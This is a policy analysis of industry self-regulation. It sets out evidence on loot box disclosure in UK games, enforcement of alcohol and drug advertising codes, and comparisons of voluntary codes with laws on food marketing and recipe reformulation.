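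Complaints about individual companies worked better. Hutch disclosed the loot boxes in *F1 Clash* after Xiao complained to the Advertising Standards Authority. Miniclip made the odds in *8 Ball Pool* easier to find after another complaint, before any formal ruling. But the authority decided only a few cases, and its usual penalty is to publish a critical ruling. Xiao and Lund report that over 90% of social media advertisements for games with loot boxes still did not mention them, although the advertising rules required it.

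The authority's sister body tried a broader approach in 2026. According to PocketGamer.biz's *UK's ASA issues enforcement notice on loot box transparency in ads*, it gave publishers three months to put loot box disclosures where customers can see them without clicking or scrolling through a long description, and planned to monitor store pages from 26 May. None of the 19 games that disclosed their loot boxes in the July 2024 sample would have met that placement requirement.

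### Ukie's reply

Ukie rejected the study's conclusions. In a statement quoted in mobilegamer.biz's *Accusations fly as researcher claims UK loot box regulations are failing*, it called the sample narrow and objected that the researchers had examined only one store, which was outside the industry's standard rating system. It also said the study overlooked parental controls on phones and other devices and had not been peer reviewed. Ukie added that it was not a regulator and had no formal enforcement powers, which confirms the weakness Xiao and Lund had identified.

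The complaint about peer review is weak. The study is a registered report, and the Royal Society, which publishes the journal, says reviewers approved the method before the researchers collected data. According to the paper, however, the plan was formally accepted on 25 March 2024, after the researchers had examined some of the January games. But they drew and examined the whole July sample, which supplies the main results, after that date. They have also published their data and screenshots, so Ukie or anyone else can check how each game was coded.

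Ukie is right that 100 iPhone games can't represent every game on every device. But regulators and journalists watch these games most closely, so the sample probably overstates compliance. Ukie is also right that games in Apple's store could not show the standard loot box label, because Apple uses its own age ratings. The researchers allowed for this by accepting any wording, however obscure, and found some in 19 games.

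The objection about parental controls is stronger. Once a parent turns on Apple's "Ask to Buy" feature, it blocks a child's purchases until the parent approves them. Under Ukie's principle, companies should provide controls that restrict loot box purchases made without a parent's "consent or knowledge", and should introduce parents to these controls through start-up processes and "unboxing". People unbox phones and consoles rather than downloaded games, so the wording gives some support to the view that controls on the device are enough.

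Xiao and Lund answer that a parent who gets a request to buy gems can't tell that the child will spend them on loot boxes. They also point out that device controls had existed for years, so a principle those controls already satisfied would have changed nothing. One publisher, Bandai Namco, asked customers not to use Ask to Buy with one of its games because the game did not support it.

Both readings of the principle are defensible. The 0% figure means that no game had its own consent step for loot boxes, but parents may still have had other means of control. The disclosure results are poor enough to support most of the study's criticism under either reading.

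Ukie also pointed to a separate evaluation that DCMS had commissioned. The consultancy PUBLIC managed the research with Xiao as an expert consultant, so it is not a wholly independent check on his work. The government released the findings in December 2026 and told the industry to strengthen its protections (DCMS, *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections*, 2026). The researchers surveyed more than 2,300 parents and nearly 2,500 children, and DCMS reported that 45% of the children had spent money on loot boxes. Parental controls were widely available and most parents knew of them, but a third of parents lacked even a basic understanding of loot boxes.

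The survey is relevant to the argument about consent, though it did not test whether games follow the rules. Ukie can cite the controls and parents' awareness of them, but a parent who doesn't know what a loot box is can't give informed consent to one, even with the controls switched on.

Ukie agreed to a new plan covering age checks, risk awareness, clearer information, and monitoring and reporting. *UK Loot Box Plan* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the plan is due in late January 2027 and that the government will consider legislation if progress is slow. A previous government made much the same threat in 2022.

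### Labels that depend on developers' answers

In April 2020 the American and European rating boards, ESRB and PEGI, announced a label for games that sell random items (loot boxes). On Google Play, developers fill in a questionnaire about their game, and an international rating system uses the answers to assign the age rating and any label. *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) checked the Google Play pages of popular games that earlier studies had found to contain loot boxes. If the label was missing, Xiao played the game for up to an hour to see whether it still sold them. Of the games with loot boxes, 71.0% had no label.

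That figure reflects the rule's coverage as much as compliance. The rating system required the label only for games that developers submitted after February 2022, and most of the best-selling games were older. Xiao describes the unlabelled games as non-compliant, which is harsh on a company that never had to use the label. But for a parent choosing a game, it makes no difference whether the label is missing because of a breach or an exemption.

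In the same study, ESRB and PEGI disagreed about the label for 40 of the 66 games that both had rated (60.6%). In 30 of those cases, one board (ESRB in all but one) had not gone back to label a game it had rated before the label existed. Another five disagreements had other innocent explanations, such as a company blocking loot boxes in the European version of its game. Without those 35 games, the boards disagreed on 5 of 31 (16.1%). They were therefore fairly consistent in applying their rules, but ESRB's rule exempted many games that people still played.

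In October 2026, PEGI's British administrator began raising the ratings of existing mobile games with loot boxes from 3, 7 or 12 to 16, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Games with loot boxes receive updated PEGI 16 rating*. PEGI had started assessing new games for paid random items four months earlier. Including older games deals with the label's main weakness, but it came six years after the label was introduced.

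Apple's privacy labels also depend on what developers declare, in this case about the data their apps collect. In a 2022 audit of 5,102 iOS apps, 3,423 (67%) were non-compliant. A store can easily publish such declarations for millions of apps, but checking them takes far more work. A developer who expects no check risks little by giving a careless or false answer.

### Loot box odds under Chinese law

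Apple requires games to disclose the odds of their loot boxes, and so does Chinese law, so researchers can compare compliance with a private rule and a legal one. Xiao and colleagues examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain in June 2021. Of the 75 games with loot boxes sold by the game's own maker, 48 (64.0%) disclosed the odds. An earlier study of Chinese games, from 2020, used the same method and found that 95.6% of 91 games disclosed them.

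The Chinese figure can't be compared directly with the 8.6% from Xiao and Lund's audit, because the two earlier studies passed a game based on one loot box, while the 8.6% includes only games that disclosed the odds for every loot box found. Xiao and Lund note that games in mainland China also often leave out the odds for minor random purchases. The most comparable British figure from 2024 is 63.0%, almost the same as in 2021. Ukie's principles seem to have added little to basic disclosure beyond what Apple's rule had already achieved.

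The law may not explain the whole gap between 64.0% and 95.6%, because the two samples differed in other ways. Companies in Britain faced only Apple's rule, while companies in China faced both that rule and the law. The studies were a year apart, and the games differed too. In China, 65.9% of games with loot boxes disclosed a "pity timer", which changes the odds as a player buys more, compared with 34.7% in Britain.

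The researchers looked at 39 games available in both countries, 35 of which sold loot boxes. In each country, 33 of the 35 (94.3%) disclosed the odds, although British law did not require it. Among games on the British list that were not available in China, only 60.7% disclosed them. The low British average therefore came largely from games that companies did not sell in China.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that companies wrote one version of a game to satisfy Chinese law and then released it everywhere. If so, the Chinese law raised compliance in Britain too, and the comparison between countries understates the law's effect. But companies that sell in China may be larger or more careful, and might have disclosed their odds without the law. A comparison at a single date can't distinguish between these explanations.

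South Korea offers a partial before-and-after test because it replaced industry self-regulation with a legal duty to disclose odds. Xiao and Lund report that disclosures became more detailed once the country enforced its law. For instance, Electronic Arts had to disclose odds of 0.045% where it had previously written "<1%".

Even with a law requiring disclosure, few Chinese games made the odds easy to find. Only four of the 91 Chinese games showed them automatically on the page where players buy loot boxes, compared with one of the 75 British games. In one Chinese game, players had to ask a customer service bot for the odds. In the British version of *8 Ball Pool*, they had to scroll to the bottom of the settings menu and tap a button about "Mini Games Information". Disclosure may do little to reduce overspending. In a survey of Chinese players, only 16.4% said they had spent less after seeing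 the odds.

### Laws that companies ignored

A legal ban can achieve little without enforcement, as Belgium's experience shows. In 2018 Belgium applied its existing gambling law to loot boxes, which made it illegal to sell them without a licence. In mid-2022, according to Xiao and Lund, 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still sold them. The gambling regulator had the money and staff to supervise the traditional gambling industry, but not a much larger number of games companies, many of them small and based abroad. Some companies reportedly complied only after Xiao published his findings and the press covered them, four years after the law was first applied to loot boxes.

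Compliance with European data protection law has also been low. Websites use cookie banners to ask visitors for permission to track them, and the law sets conditions for valid consent. Measured compliance was 2.94% in 2018, the year the law took effect, and 30.66% in 2024. Both rates are lower than the 64.0% compliance with Apple's private rule on disclosing loot box odds. The comparison is loose because consent must meet several legal conditions to be valid, while the loot box studies accepted almost any disclosure of odds.

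The Belgian and cookie-banner cases suggest that companies can ignore laws as well as codes. A law can be as ineffective as Ukie's threat of fines if its regulator has too little money or too many companies to watch. But a regulator that gets more resources can start to enforce an existing law, whereas Ukie would first need powers it has never had. In November 2026, the European Commission published a proposal to add specific rules on loot boxes for minors. WH Partners' *The Proposed Digital Fairness Act* (2026) outlines the proposal, which imposes no duties yet.

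Compliance may also depend on how easy a platform makes it. In a 2026 study of YouTube, use of a built-in disclosure tool was associated with much higher compliance. People who use the tool may already be more willing to disclose, which could explain part of the difference. The loot box audits suggest that ease alone is not enough. Xiao and Lund estimate that adding a disclosure to an App Store description takes a few minutes, yet more than three quarters of the games with loot boxes in their July sample had none.

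## How violations are found and punished

For enforcement to work, someone has to notice a violation, someone has to judge it, the offender has to be penalized, and other firms and the public have to hear about it. Ukie's enforcement failed at the third step because it had no power to impose the fines it threatened. Research on alcohol and drug advertising shows how often each step fails.

### What evaluations report about enforcement

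The scoping review *Legal and regulatory instruments for NCD prevention* covers studies from OECD countries published between 2000 and mid-2020. Its 27 evaluations of self-regulation, most about marketing codes for food and alcohol, described enforcement as follows.

| What the evaluation reported | Number |
|---|---|
| No details of monitoring, of enforcement, or of both | 12 |
| No monitoring and no enforcement | 5 |
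| Some monitoring but no enforcement | 5 |
| Some enforcement | 7 |

The numbers add up to 29 because some evaluations fall into more than one group. The seven codes with some enforcement had little of it. Two had powers that nobody used. Under the other five, the strongest steps were to ask for an advertisement's removal, publish a list of offenders or exclude a company from the code. Any monitoring relied on complaints or annual reports.

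About half of the review's 90 evaluations of government regulation also didn't describe monitoring or enforcement, so the reporting gaps aren't limited to voluntary codes. The codes in the twelve evaluations without details may still have been enforced.

The original researchers judged only two of the 27 self-regulatory schemes at least partly effective, compared with 58 of the 90 government ones. The reviewers recorded these verdicts without checking how good each study was. Most of the self-regulatory codes restricted marketing, while most of the laws restricted where or to whom a product could be sold. Weak enforcement may explain some of the difference in effectiveness, but the review can't show how much. The only code that researchers judged fully effective was one that a public health organisation had set up to counter the alcohol industry's own scheme.

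### Who complains

A trade body that waits for complaints saves the cost of looking for violations, but it hears about an advertisement only if somebody sees it, knows that a code exists and bothers to complain. In *Does industry self-regulation protect young people from exposure to alcohol marketing?*, Noel and Babor reviewed what happens to complaints about alcohol advertising. They found only three peer-reviewed papers, all Australian, and otherwise relied on reports by campaign groups, research centres and the industry.

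One of those reports allows a rough estimate of what share of violations lead to an adverse ruling. The European Forum for Responsible Drinking, an industry group, identified 249 alcohol advertisements broadcast in 15 European countries in 2006 that broke either an industry code or French law. People had complained about only 50 of them, and adjudicators had upheld 15 complaints. About 6% of the violating advertisements (15 of 249) therefore received an adverse ruling.

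The data on drug promotion are better. Medicines regulators in Britain and Sweden have delegated much of the policing of drug advertising to the industry's trade associations, an arrangement called co-regulation. Each association has set up one body to handle complaints and another to hear appeals. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) counted the complaints in both countries from 2004 to 2012. The two schemes received similar numbers of complaints, but from very different sources.

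| Source of complaint | Britain (933 complaints) | Sweden (916 complaints) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug companies | 26% | 28% |
| Health professionals | 40% | 7.4% |
| Other individuals | 21% | 3.7% |
| National medicines regulator | 0.8% | 11% |
| The scheme's own monitoring | 0.2% | 47% |

Swedish companies must send copies of their printed and online advertisements to the scheme's examiner, a doctor who checks them for violations. This monitoring led to 430 cases, nearly half of Sweden's total, including 44% of the serious ones. The British scheme's rules also require monitoring, but it led to two formal cases in nine years, though the scheme settled some others informally.

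However, monitoring advertisements doesn't reveal what sales representatives tell doctors or how companies entertain their guests. In Britain, where the scheme keeps complainants' names confidential, current and former drug company employees made 45 complaints, while Swedish employees made none. In one serious British case, Bayer invited health professionals to a 75-minute meeting followed by a champagne reception and a gourmet dinner. No serious Swedish case concerned gifts or hospitality. Swedish companies may have behaved better, but it is at least as likely that monitoring under their scheme focused on other kinds of violation.

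In Canada, most complaints about drug promotion come from competing companies. *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes* found 47 complaints under the country's two promotion codes between 2012 and 2021, 40 of them from companies against competitors. The British scheme received 148 complaints in 2020 alone. The low Canadian number is poor evidence of good conduct. In a survey of doctors in Vancouver and Montreal, sales representatives gave no safety information in almost two thirds of visits, although the industry's code requires full and factual information.

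Competitors make useful complainants because they know the products and can afford to prepare a case, but they have little reason to object to a claim that helps the whole industry. *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden* (Zetterqvist and Mulinari, 2013) is consistent with this concern. It examined the 124 different antidepressant advertisements that appeared in Sweden's main medical journal from 1994 to 2003. The industry's bodies found violations in 15 of the 28 that claimed one drug was better than another, but in none of the 16 that exaggerated how well a drug worked in general.

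All 16 claimed that at least 75% of patients responded to treatment. In the trials that companies had submitted to the Swedish regulator, an average of 48% responded, compared with 32% on a placebo. Competitors' self-interest can't fully explain why the general claims went unchallenged, because the scheme's own examiner started half of the 24 cases and didn't challenge them either.

### Who judges the complaints

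Most of the panels Noel and Babor describe consist largely of people with legal or business backgrounds. The US Beer Institute's three panelists were a marketing professor, a lawyer and a media production expert, and all appeared to have conflicts of interest. Two thirds of the council of Britain's Advertising Standards Authority came from outside advertising, but none of its members had a background in public health. The share of complaints about alcohol advertising that panels upheld varied greatly.

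| Panel or country | Complaints | Upheld at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2004–05 | 14 advertisements | 0 |
| US Beer Institute, 2006–14 | 14 | 1 (7%) |
| Canada, 2004 | 230 | 24 (10%) |
| Five EU countries | 199 | 24% |
| Denmark, 2000–05 | 59 | 37 (63%) |
| US Distilled Spirits Council, 2008–15 | 40 | 27 (68%) |
| Australian public health panel, 2012–13 | 200 | 136 (68%) |

A low rate of upheld complaints could mean that a complaints board is lenient or that people make weak complaints. The 2004–05 Australian study tested this by submitting complaints only about advertisements that an expert panel had already found in breach, and the board upheld none of them. In an earlier test, from 1986 and 1987, members of the public had judged the advertisements, and the industry's council rejected all but one of 16 complaints. Both tests depend on the raters having read the code correctly,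 and raters often read codes more strictly than companies do. But a board that rejects every case selected by experts is either very lenient or applying a very permissive code, and the public is poorly protected in both cases.

Panels may also treat complainants and companies unequally. The Marin Institute, an American group that campaigns against the alcohol industry, examined the Distilled Spirits Council's rulings from 2004 to 2007. Complaints from inside the industry were 12.7 times as likely to succeed as complaints from outside. The council was also three times as likely to rule against a company that had no representative on its board as against one that had. Favouritism could explain both results, but the figures don't rule out that competitors prepared better complaints, or that the large companies that sit on boards advertised more carefully.

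In Canada, one drug promotion code belongs to the manufacturers' association, Innovative Medicines Canada, which upheld none of the six complaints it reported and has published nothing about complaints since 2018. The other belongs to the Pharmaceutical Advertising Advisory Board, whose members include doctors, pharmacists and consumers as well as manufacturers. The board upheld 81 of 114 allegations (71%). The codes cover different conduct and six complaints are very few, but the contrast is consistent with the critics' view that an industry should not judge itself.

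### What happens to an ordinary complaint

Mahomedy, Nzimande and Goldstein (2026), in *Effectiveness of advertising complaint mechanisms in South Africa*, tested complaint systems by posing as members of the public. They chose nine of 112 advertisements and made eleven complaints about them. They judged that none of the complaints had a satisfactory outcome on the substance.

The cases show how persistent a complainant must be. The Advertising Regulatory Board, the industry's self-regulator, rejected a complaint about a radio advertisement for alcohol because it said the complaint had arrived after the 90-day limit. When the researchers showed that it had arrived in time, the board said that too much time had passed to establish which programme had aired around the advertisement, and found no violation. In another case, the broadcaster denied having shown two fast food advertisements. The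 board took 59 days to decide, partly because the researchers' reply went into its junk mail.

Some complaints failed because the rules allowed the advertisements, rather than because of how the complaints were handled. The South African alcohol code allows radio and television advertisements from noon on Saturdays and Sundays, when many children are at home, so even an efficient board would have rejected a complaint about the timing of a Saturday afternoon advertisement.

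The total of eleven failures overstates the problem, because the researchers deliberately included two harmless advertisements and sent some complaints to the wrong organisation to see whether staff would redirect them. The abstract reports that nine complaints failed on procedure, but the ratings of individual cases seem to support only six. The worst response came from a public authority, the City of Johannesburg, which had still not answered two complaints about alcohol billboards near schools after a year, despite four reminders.

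### How long a ruling takes

A ruling does little good if the campaign has already finished. In the Swedish antidepressant cases, the median time between an advertisement's first appearance and a ruling against it was 15 weeks, and a quarter of the cases took 47 weeks or more. By the time of the ruling, the journal had typically printed the offending material seven times.

Most of the delay came before anyone had complained. According to the scheme's examiner, most rulings came within a month of the complaint. Cases that the examiner started himself moved faster than those that began with an outside complaint. Looking for violations earlier would therefore have saved more time than hiring more judges.

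Companies usually stopped using the material within two or three weeks of a ruling, but in three of the 23 cases they kept using it. In the worst case, Lundbeck advertised its drug Cipramil for another 88 weeks with a claim that the industry's own bodies had found misleading, and it received no further reprimand.

### What a violation costs

Noel and Babor found no case in which an alcohol company paid a penalty for an admitted violation, beyond having to withdraw the advertisement. Drug companies do pay, but very little. Over the ten years of the Swedish study, they paid about €108,000 for misleading antidepressant advertisements, while antidepressant sales came to about €1.2 billion. The fines as a share of sales were

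€108,000 ÷ €1,200,000,000 = 0.00009, or 0.009%.

The fines came to nine cents for every €1,000 of sales. If the misleading claims raised sales by just 0.01%, they brought in €120,000, more than all the fines combined.

The fines look smallest when compared with total sales, most of which would have happened without any misleading advertisement, so Zetterqvist and Mulinari also compared the fines with the cost of the advertising. Companies spent roughly €940,000 on the advertisements that broke the code, and the fines added about 11% to that cost. A company that expects an advertisement to earn back several times what it cost can accept an extra 11%. The standard fine has risen from €1,100 in 1994 to between €4,500 and €15,800, depending on the offence, but the number of rulings against companies did not fall in response.

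The chance of being caught matters as much as the size of the fine. In the simplest theory of deterrence, a company obeys a rule if

p × F > G,

where p is the probability of a penalty, F is the fine and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. If p is 6%, as in the European alcohol figures, the fine has to be about 17 times the gain (1 ÷ 0.06). Doubling the rate of detection would halve the fine needed. The formula leaves out reputation and conscience, which also influence companies, but it shows why a small fine and a low risk of detection make such a weak combination.

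Later figures for all drug promotion are similar. Zetterqvist and colleagues found that between 2009 and 2012, companies paid an average of €447,000 a year in Sweden and €765,000 in Britain, or about 0.014% and 0.005% of sales. In roughly the same period, the US government recovered nearly $10.5 billion under a law that rewards whistleblowers, equal to 0.8% of prescription drug sales. The American cases covered more than advertising, so the comparison is loose. The European charges were also meant to fund the schemes, not to punish companies, and in Britain they don't cover the scheme's costs.

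Canada's drug manufacturers' association can impose higher fines, and a company that broke its code four times in a year could owe the maximum of 250,000 Canadian dollars. Companies spent between 2.1 and 14 million dollars promoting each of the 50 most heavily promoted drugs in 2016, so that fine would add about 2% to 12% to the cost of promoting one of them. The association upheld no complaints in the years for which it published results, so no company was fined in those years.

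### Whether publicity makes up for low fines

The British drug scheme regards publicity as its main sanction. It advertises serious violations in the professional press, and has sometimes publicly reprimanded companies, audited them or suspended them from the trade association. The Swedish scheme publishes its case reports but has no policy of reprimanding companies publicly. It can order a company to issue a correction, but never did so between 2004 and 2012.

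The British record doesn't suggest that publicity alone is enough to deter companies. The Canadian study cites research by Vilhelmsson and colleagues on British rulings about off-label promotion (advertising a drug for uses the regulator has not approved). Over ten years, 19 of the 41 companies in breach offended more than once, and ten offended at least three times. Large companies promote more drugs and so have more chances to break the rules, but the embarrassment evidently didn't stop many of them from reoffending.

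The number of rulings against companies fell in both countries between 2004 and 2012. In Sweden it fell by 23%, but the amount of advertising that companies submitted fell by 41%, so rulings per item submitted rose by about 30% (0.77 ÷ 0.59 = 1.31). The number of rulings may have fallen because companies advertised less, rather than because their advertising became more honest.

### What reviews find about deterrence

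*Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations*, by Ishwardat, van Steenbergen and colleagues, reviewed 35 articles on how regulators influence companies. Six of the nine studies of inspections linked them to better compliance or to conduct beyond what the law required. Only six of the twelve studies of sanctions found such a link, while three had mixed results and three found no effect or a negative one.

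Inspections may do better because they raise the chance of detection and can teach managers what the rules require. Knowledge of the rules was associated with better compliance in five of six studies. All eight studies of personal convictions and goals, such as a sense of duty to comply or a manager's commitment to the environment, linked them to better conduct. Sanctions can still influence firms that are never sanctioned themselves. Shimshack and Ward found that a penalty for one American polluter cut violations at other plants by about two thirds. An industry scheme that keeps its rulings private loses this effect on other firms.

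Two studies of naming and shaming both found that it helped. In one, by Foulon and colleagues, a published list of polluters predicted compliance better than sanctions did. These results are more encouraging than the record of repeat offenders in British drug promotion, but they come from only two studies, and the list supplemented environmental law rather than replacing it.

Ishwardat and colleagues did not search the literature systematically for their review, and they counted studies without weighing the size of each effect. All but one of the studies came entirely from Western countries. A Dutch financial regulator paid for 80% of the work and employed several of the researchers, which is a conflict of interest. Regulators also tend to inspect and punish the firms they already suspect, so a simple comparison can make enforcement look useless or harmful. The main limitation is that the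 review covers outside regulators, and an industry body that adopts inspections may not get the same results if its members pay the inspectors and can leave.

A more systematic meta-analysis by Schell-Busey and colleagues reached a compatible result. The only single strategy it found to deter companies was regulatory policy, which includes inspections. The researchers recommend an approach similar to responsive regulation, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves to harsher measures if a company does not cooperate. A voluntary scheme can take the first steps, but it has few harsher measures to use unless a government backs it.

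There is some doubt about how far to trust the meta-analysis. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades reviews, gives it a confidence rating of "low", but rates *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier report by many of the same researchers, as "high". Schell-Busey and colleagues themselves ask for clearer definitions of corporate crime and for evaluations of specific programmes.

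### Checks that don't depend on complaints

Instead of relying on complaints, a scheme can check advertisements before anyone sees them. In 1998, reviewers in a voluntary Canadian scheme examined 5,200 alcohol advertisements. They approved 44% as submitted, approved another 44% after changes and rejected 12%. They required changes to or rejected about 2,900 advertisements in one year, whereas complaints about Canadian alcohol advertising in 2004 led to 24 adverse rulings. Prior checks can't correct a weak code, but they avoid the long delay of the Swedish rulings.

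Canada's Pharmaceutical Advertising Advisory Board also checks drug advertisements in advance. Only 12 of the 41 complaints it received concerned material it had already approved. In a comparison of medical journal advertisements, however, the Canadian ones were only slightly more informative than those in Australia, where the industry regulates itself. Advertisements in the United States, where a government agency regulates them directly, were much better.

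Prior approval suits advertisements because each one is a finished product. It is much less suitable for ongoing conduct, such as how a social media company handles illegal posts. For such conduct, a law or code can require an audit, in which an outside firm examines the company's records and systems and reports whether it meets its obligations. An auditor can see internal evidence that a member of the public making a complaint could not.

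Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties and any commitments it made under the Act's codes of conduct. Companies can choose whether to join a code, but those that join must have their compliance audited. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. If it is negative or positive with comments, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

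The platform selects and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending it. The Act limits this conflict of interest. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year, may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. But a platform that dislikes a strict auditor can still hire another one the following year.

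Even an honest auditor needs a clear standard. If a platform has promised only to take "reasonable" steps, the auditor must decide what is reasonable, often using evidence and measures that the platform supplies. In factory audits, suppliers similarly learned to produce good scores without improving working conditions.

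## Whether voluntary codes reduce harm, and how they compare with law

A voluntary code does little good if the harm it targets stays the same, even when firms follow the code and auditors check that they do. Systematic reviews have examined outcomes for food, where researchers can compare voluntary codes with laws. The research on voluntary environmental programmes is patchier. Laws work better than voluntary codes in most of this research, but the size of the difference depends heavily on what each study compares. When food companies have agreed to change their recipes, voluntary schemes have worked almost as well as laws.

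### Three comparisons and how each can mislead

Some studies compare harm before and after a rule begins, so their results also reflect unrelated changes. For example, if new television channels open and sell cheap advertising slots, a code may appear to have failed even though companies followed it.

Other studies compare signatories with non-signatories, often at a single date, which can hide an improvement. Suppose a large company signs a code and cuts its advertisements for unhealthy food from 1,000 a week to 700, while a small company outside the code keeps running 200. A researcher who counts only after the code begins will find that the signatory runs three and a half times as many advertisements as the small company, and will miss the 30% cut.

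Voluntary programmes can also look more effective than they are because of which firms join them. STAP (2020), the scientific advisory panel of an international environmental fund, warns that firms with good environmental practices are especially likely to join.

A third group of studies compares a voluntary rule with a mandatory one, usually in different places. Places that pass a law may have voters who already worry about the problem and would have changed their habits without it. Laws also tend to cover more than codes, so a law may get better results because of its wider scope rather than its legal force.

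The choice of comparison can reverse a finding. Powell and colleagues studied the American food industry's advertising initiative three times in the years up to 2013. Two before-and-after studies pointed to an improvement in the food advertising children saw. The third compared signatories with other companies and found that more of the signatories' advertisements during children's programmes were for food high in fat, sugar or salt.

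### What happened to food marketing

Those three studies are among the 44 in *Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing*, by Boyland and colleagues. The World Health Organization (WHO) commissioned the review for its 2023 guideline, *Policies to protect children from the harmful impact of food marketing*. All 44 were observational, and 39 compared a policy with no policy. Of those 39, nine compared the periods before and after a mandatory policy began, ten did the same for a voluntary measure, and 15 compared signatories with non-signatories. Four more made both of the last two comparisons, and one compared Canadian provinces with and without a law.

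The studies measured such different things that the reviewers could not calculate an average effect. Instead they counted votes, recording whether each study's result favoured the policy, went against it or showed no difference. Vote counting does not account for the size of an effect, so a small fall in advertising counts as much as a large one.

On children's exposure to food marketing, WHO reports favourable results in five of seven studies of mandatory policies (71%) and eight of 26 studies of voluntary ones (31%). The gap shrinks when the review's individual results are sorted by method, which weakens what looks like a strong case for legislation.

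| Type of rule and comparison | Favourable | No difference | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory, before and after | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Voluntary, before and after | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Voluntary, signatories against non-signatories | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Voluntary, both comparisons | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Six out of ten before-and-after studies favoured voluntary measures, which is close to the share for mandatory ones. If one favourable study of a law had gone the other way, the mandatory share would have dropped to 57%, below the voluntary share. Nearly all the unfavourable results for codes came from comparisons of signatories with non-signatories. Boyland and colleagues say that before-and-after studies may be more informative, because signatories differ from other companies in size and in what they sell. A law has no non-signatories, so researchers can't make the same comparison, and the evidence on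 laws doesn't include the type of study in which codes did worst.

This doesn't show that codes work as well as laws. Five of the six favourable before-and-after results for codes concern the same American initiative, and four of the six come from studies that reported no statistical test. The evidence for laws has the same weaknesses. Four of its five favourable results had no statistical test, and two of them come from evaluations of one British rule by Ofcom, the regulator that introduced it.

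Voluntary codes did worse on the power of marketing, the reviewers' term for persuasive content such as cartoon characters and free toys. All three studies of mandatory policies had favourable results, compared with one of 13 studies of voluntary measures. Differences in study method explain less of this gap, because none of the three studies that only compared marketing before and after a voluntary measure had a favourable result. In Germany, for example, advertisements for unhealthy food became more likely to feature a promotional character after companies made the European Union pledge.

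Laws also have gaps. Between 2007 and 2009, Britain phased in a ban on television advertisements for unhealthy food during programmes made for children or particularly appealing to them. Ofcom found that children saw 52% fewer of these advertisements in and around such programmes once the ban was fully in force. Adams and colleagues looked at all the television children watched and found no fall in exposure, because companies had moved their advertisements to adult programmes. Ofcom also found that companies used fewer licensed cartoon characters but more than twice as many celebrities.

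### What families bought

Purchases are closer to the harm these rules are meant to prevent, but only five studies measured them. The two that concerned voluntary measures had favourable results. American households with children bought bubble gum less often after the advertising initiative began, and families in Singapore kept less unhealthy food at home after an advertising code took effect. Neither result is strong evidence that codes improve diets, because bubble gum is a tiny part of what children eat, and a before-and-after study of households in a single country can't rule out other causes.

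The results for mandatory rules were mixed. After the British restrictions, households with children spent £6.20 less per person each quarter on unhealthy food and £2.70 less on unhealthy drinks, a total of about £36 a year. In San Francisco, restaurants sold more children's meals after the city restricted the toys that came with them. Quebec has restricted advertising to children by law since 1980, and the results of a study of fast food there favoured the law over the voluntary approach elsewhere in Canada.

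In a 2018 study, Kovic and colleagues compared national sales figures for far more foods than the bubble gum study covered. Junk food sales per person fell significantly in countries with government rules on advertising but not in countries with self-regulation. However, countries that legislate may also tax sugary drinks or run health campaigns, and we can't tell from the sales figures how much each measure contributed.

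Only one study measured what children ate. In that study, children in Singapore reported eating fewer potato crisps after the code began, though the change came entirely from those aged 13 to 16. WHO's chart of the results lists this study under mandatory policies, but Boyland and colleagues classify the Singapore code as voluntary. None of the 44 studies measured obesity, tooth decay or disease.

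### How certain the food evidence is

The reviewers used GRADE, a standard system that rates evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Observational studies start at a lower level than randomised trials, and reviewers lower the rating further if results conflict. They rated the evidence on exposure and power as very low, and the evidence on purchases as low. These ratings cover voluntary and mandatory policies together, so they give no reason to trust the results for laws more than those for codes. Boyland and colleagues argue that GRADE may be too harsh on this kind of research, because governments can't assign advertising laws at random.

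Four studies, three of them in Quebec, compared a mandatory policy directly with a voluntary one. The reviewers concluded that favourable effects were more likely under mandatory policies. On exposure alone, however, one study favoured the mandatory policy, one found no difference and one favoured the voluntary one.

It is also unclear whether legal force explains the better results for laws. According to WHO, five of six studies were favourable when a government decided which foods counted as unhealthy, compared with eight of 25 when companies decided. Governments usually write the definitions in laws and companies usually write those in codes, so this is almost the same comparison as mandatory rules against voluntary ones. The laws in the review were also more likely to protect children over 12. A strict code might do as well as a strict law, but researchers have had few strict codes to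 study.

WHO recommended mandatory restrictions and labelled the recommendation "conditional". Its nutrition director, Francesco Branca, was more definite when WHO published the guideline, saying that calls for responsible marketing "have not had a meaningful impact" (UN Geneva, 2023). The review supports a weaker claim, that nobody has convincingly shown a meaningful impact.

### Recipes, where voluntary targets did better

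Voluntary schemes have a better record on reformulation, which means changing a product's recipe, for instance by using less salt. *The Impact of Non-Fiscal Mandatory and Voluntary Policies and Interventions* (Packer, Michalopoulou and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 77 studies from 19 countries on measures other than taxes, such as salt targets, front-of-pack labels and limits on trans fats. Of these, 68 dealt with policies that were either wholly mandatory or wholly voluntary.

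| Change in recipes | Mandatory | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 15 | 40 |
| No change | 2 | 3 |
| Mixed | 0 | 5 |
| Worsened | 0 | 3 |

The review's headline figures are improvements in 100% of mandatory cases and 93% of voluntary ones, but these exclude studies with mixed results or no change. With every study included, the shares are 88% (15 of 17) and 78% (40 of 51). Mandatory policies still did better, and none made recipes worse, but most voluntary policies were also followed by improvements.

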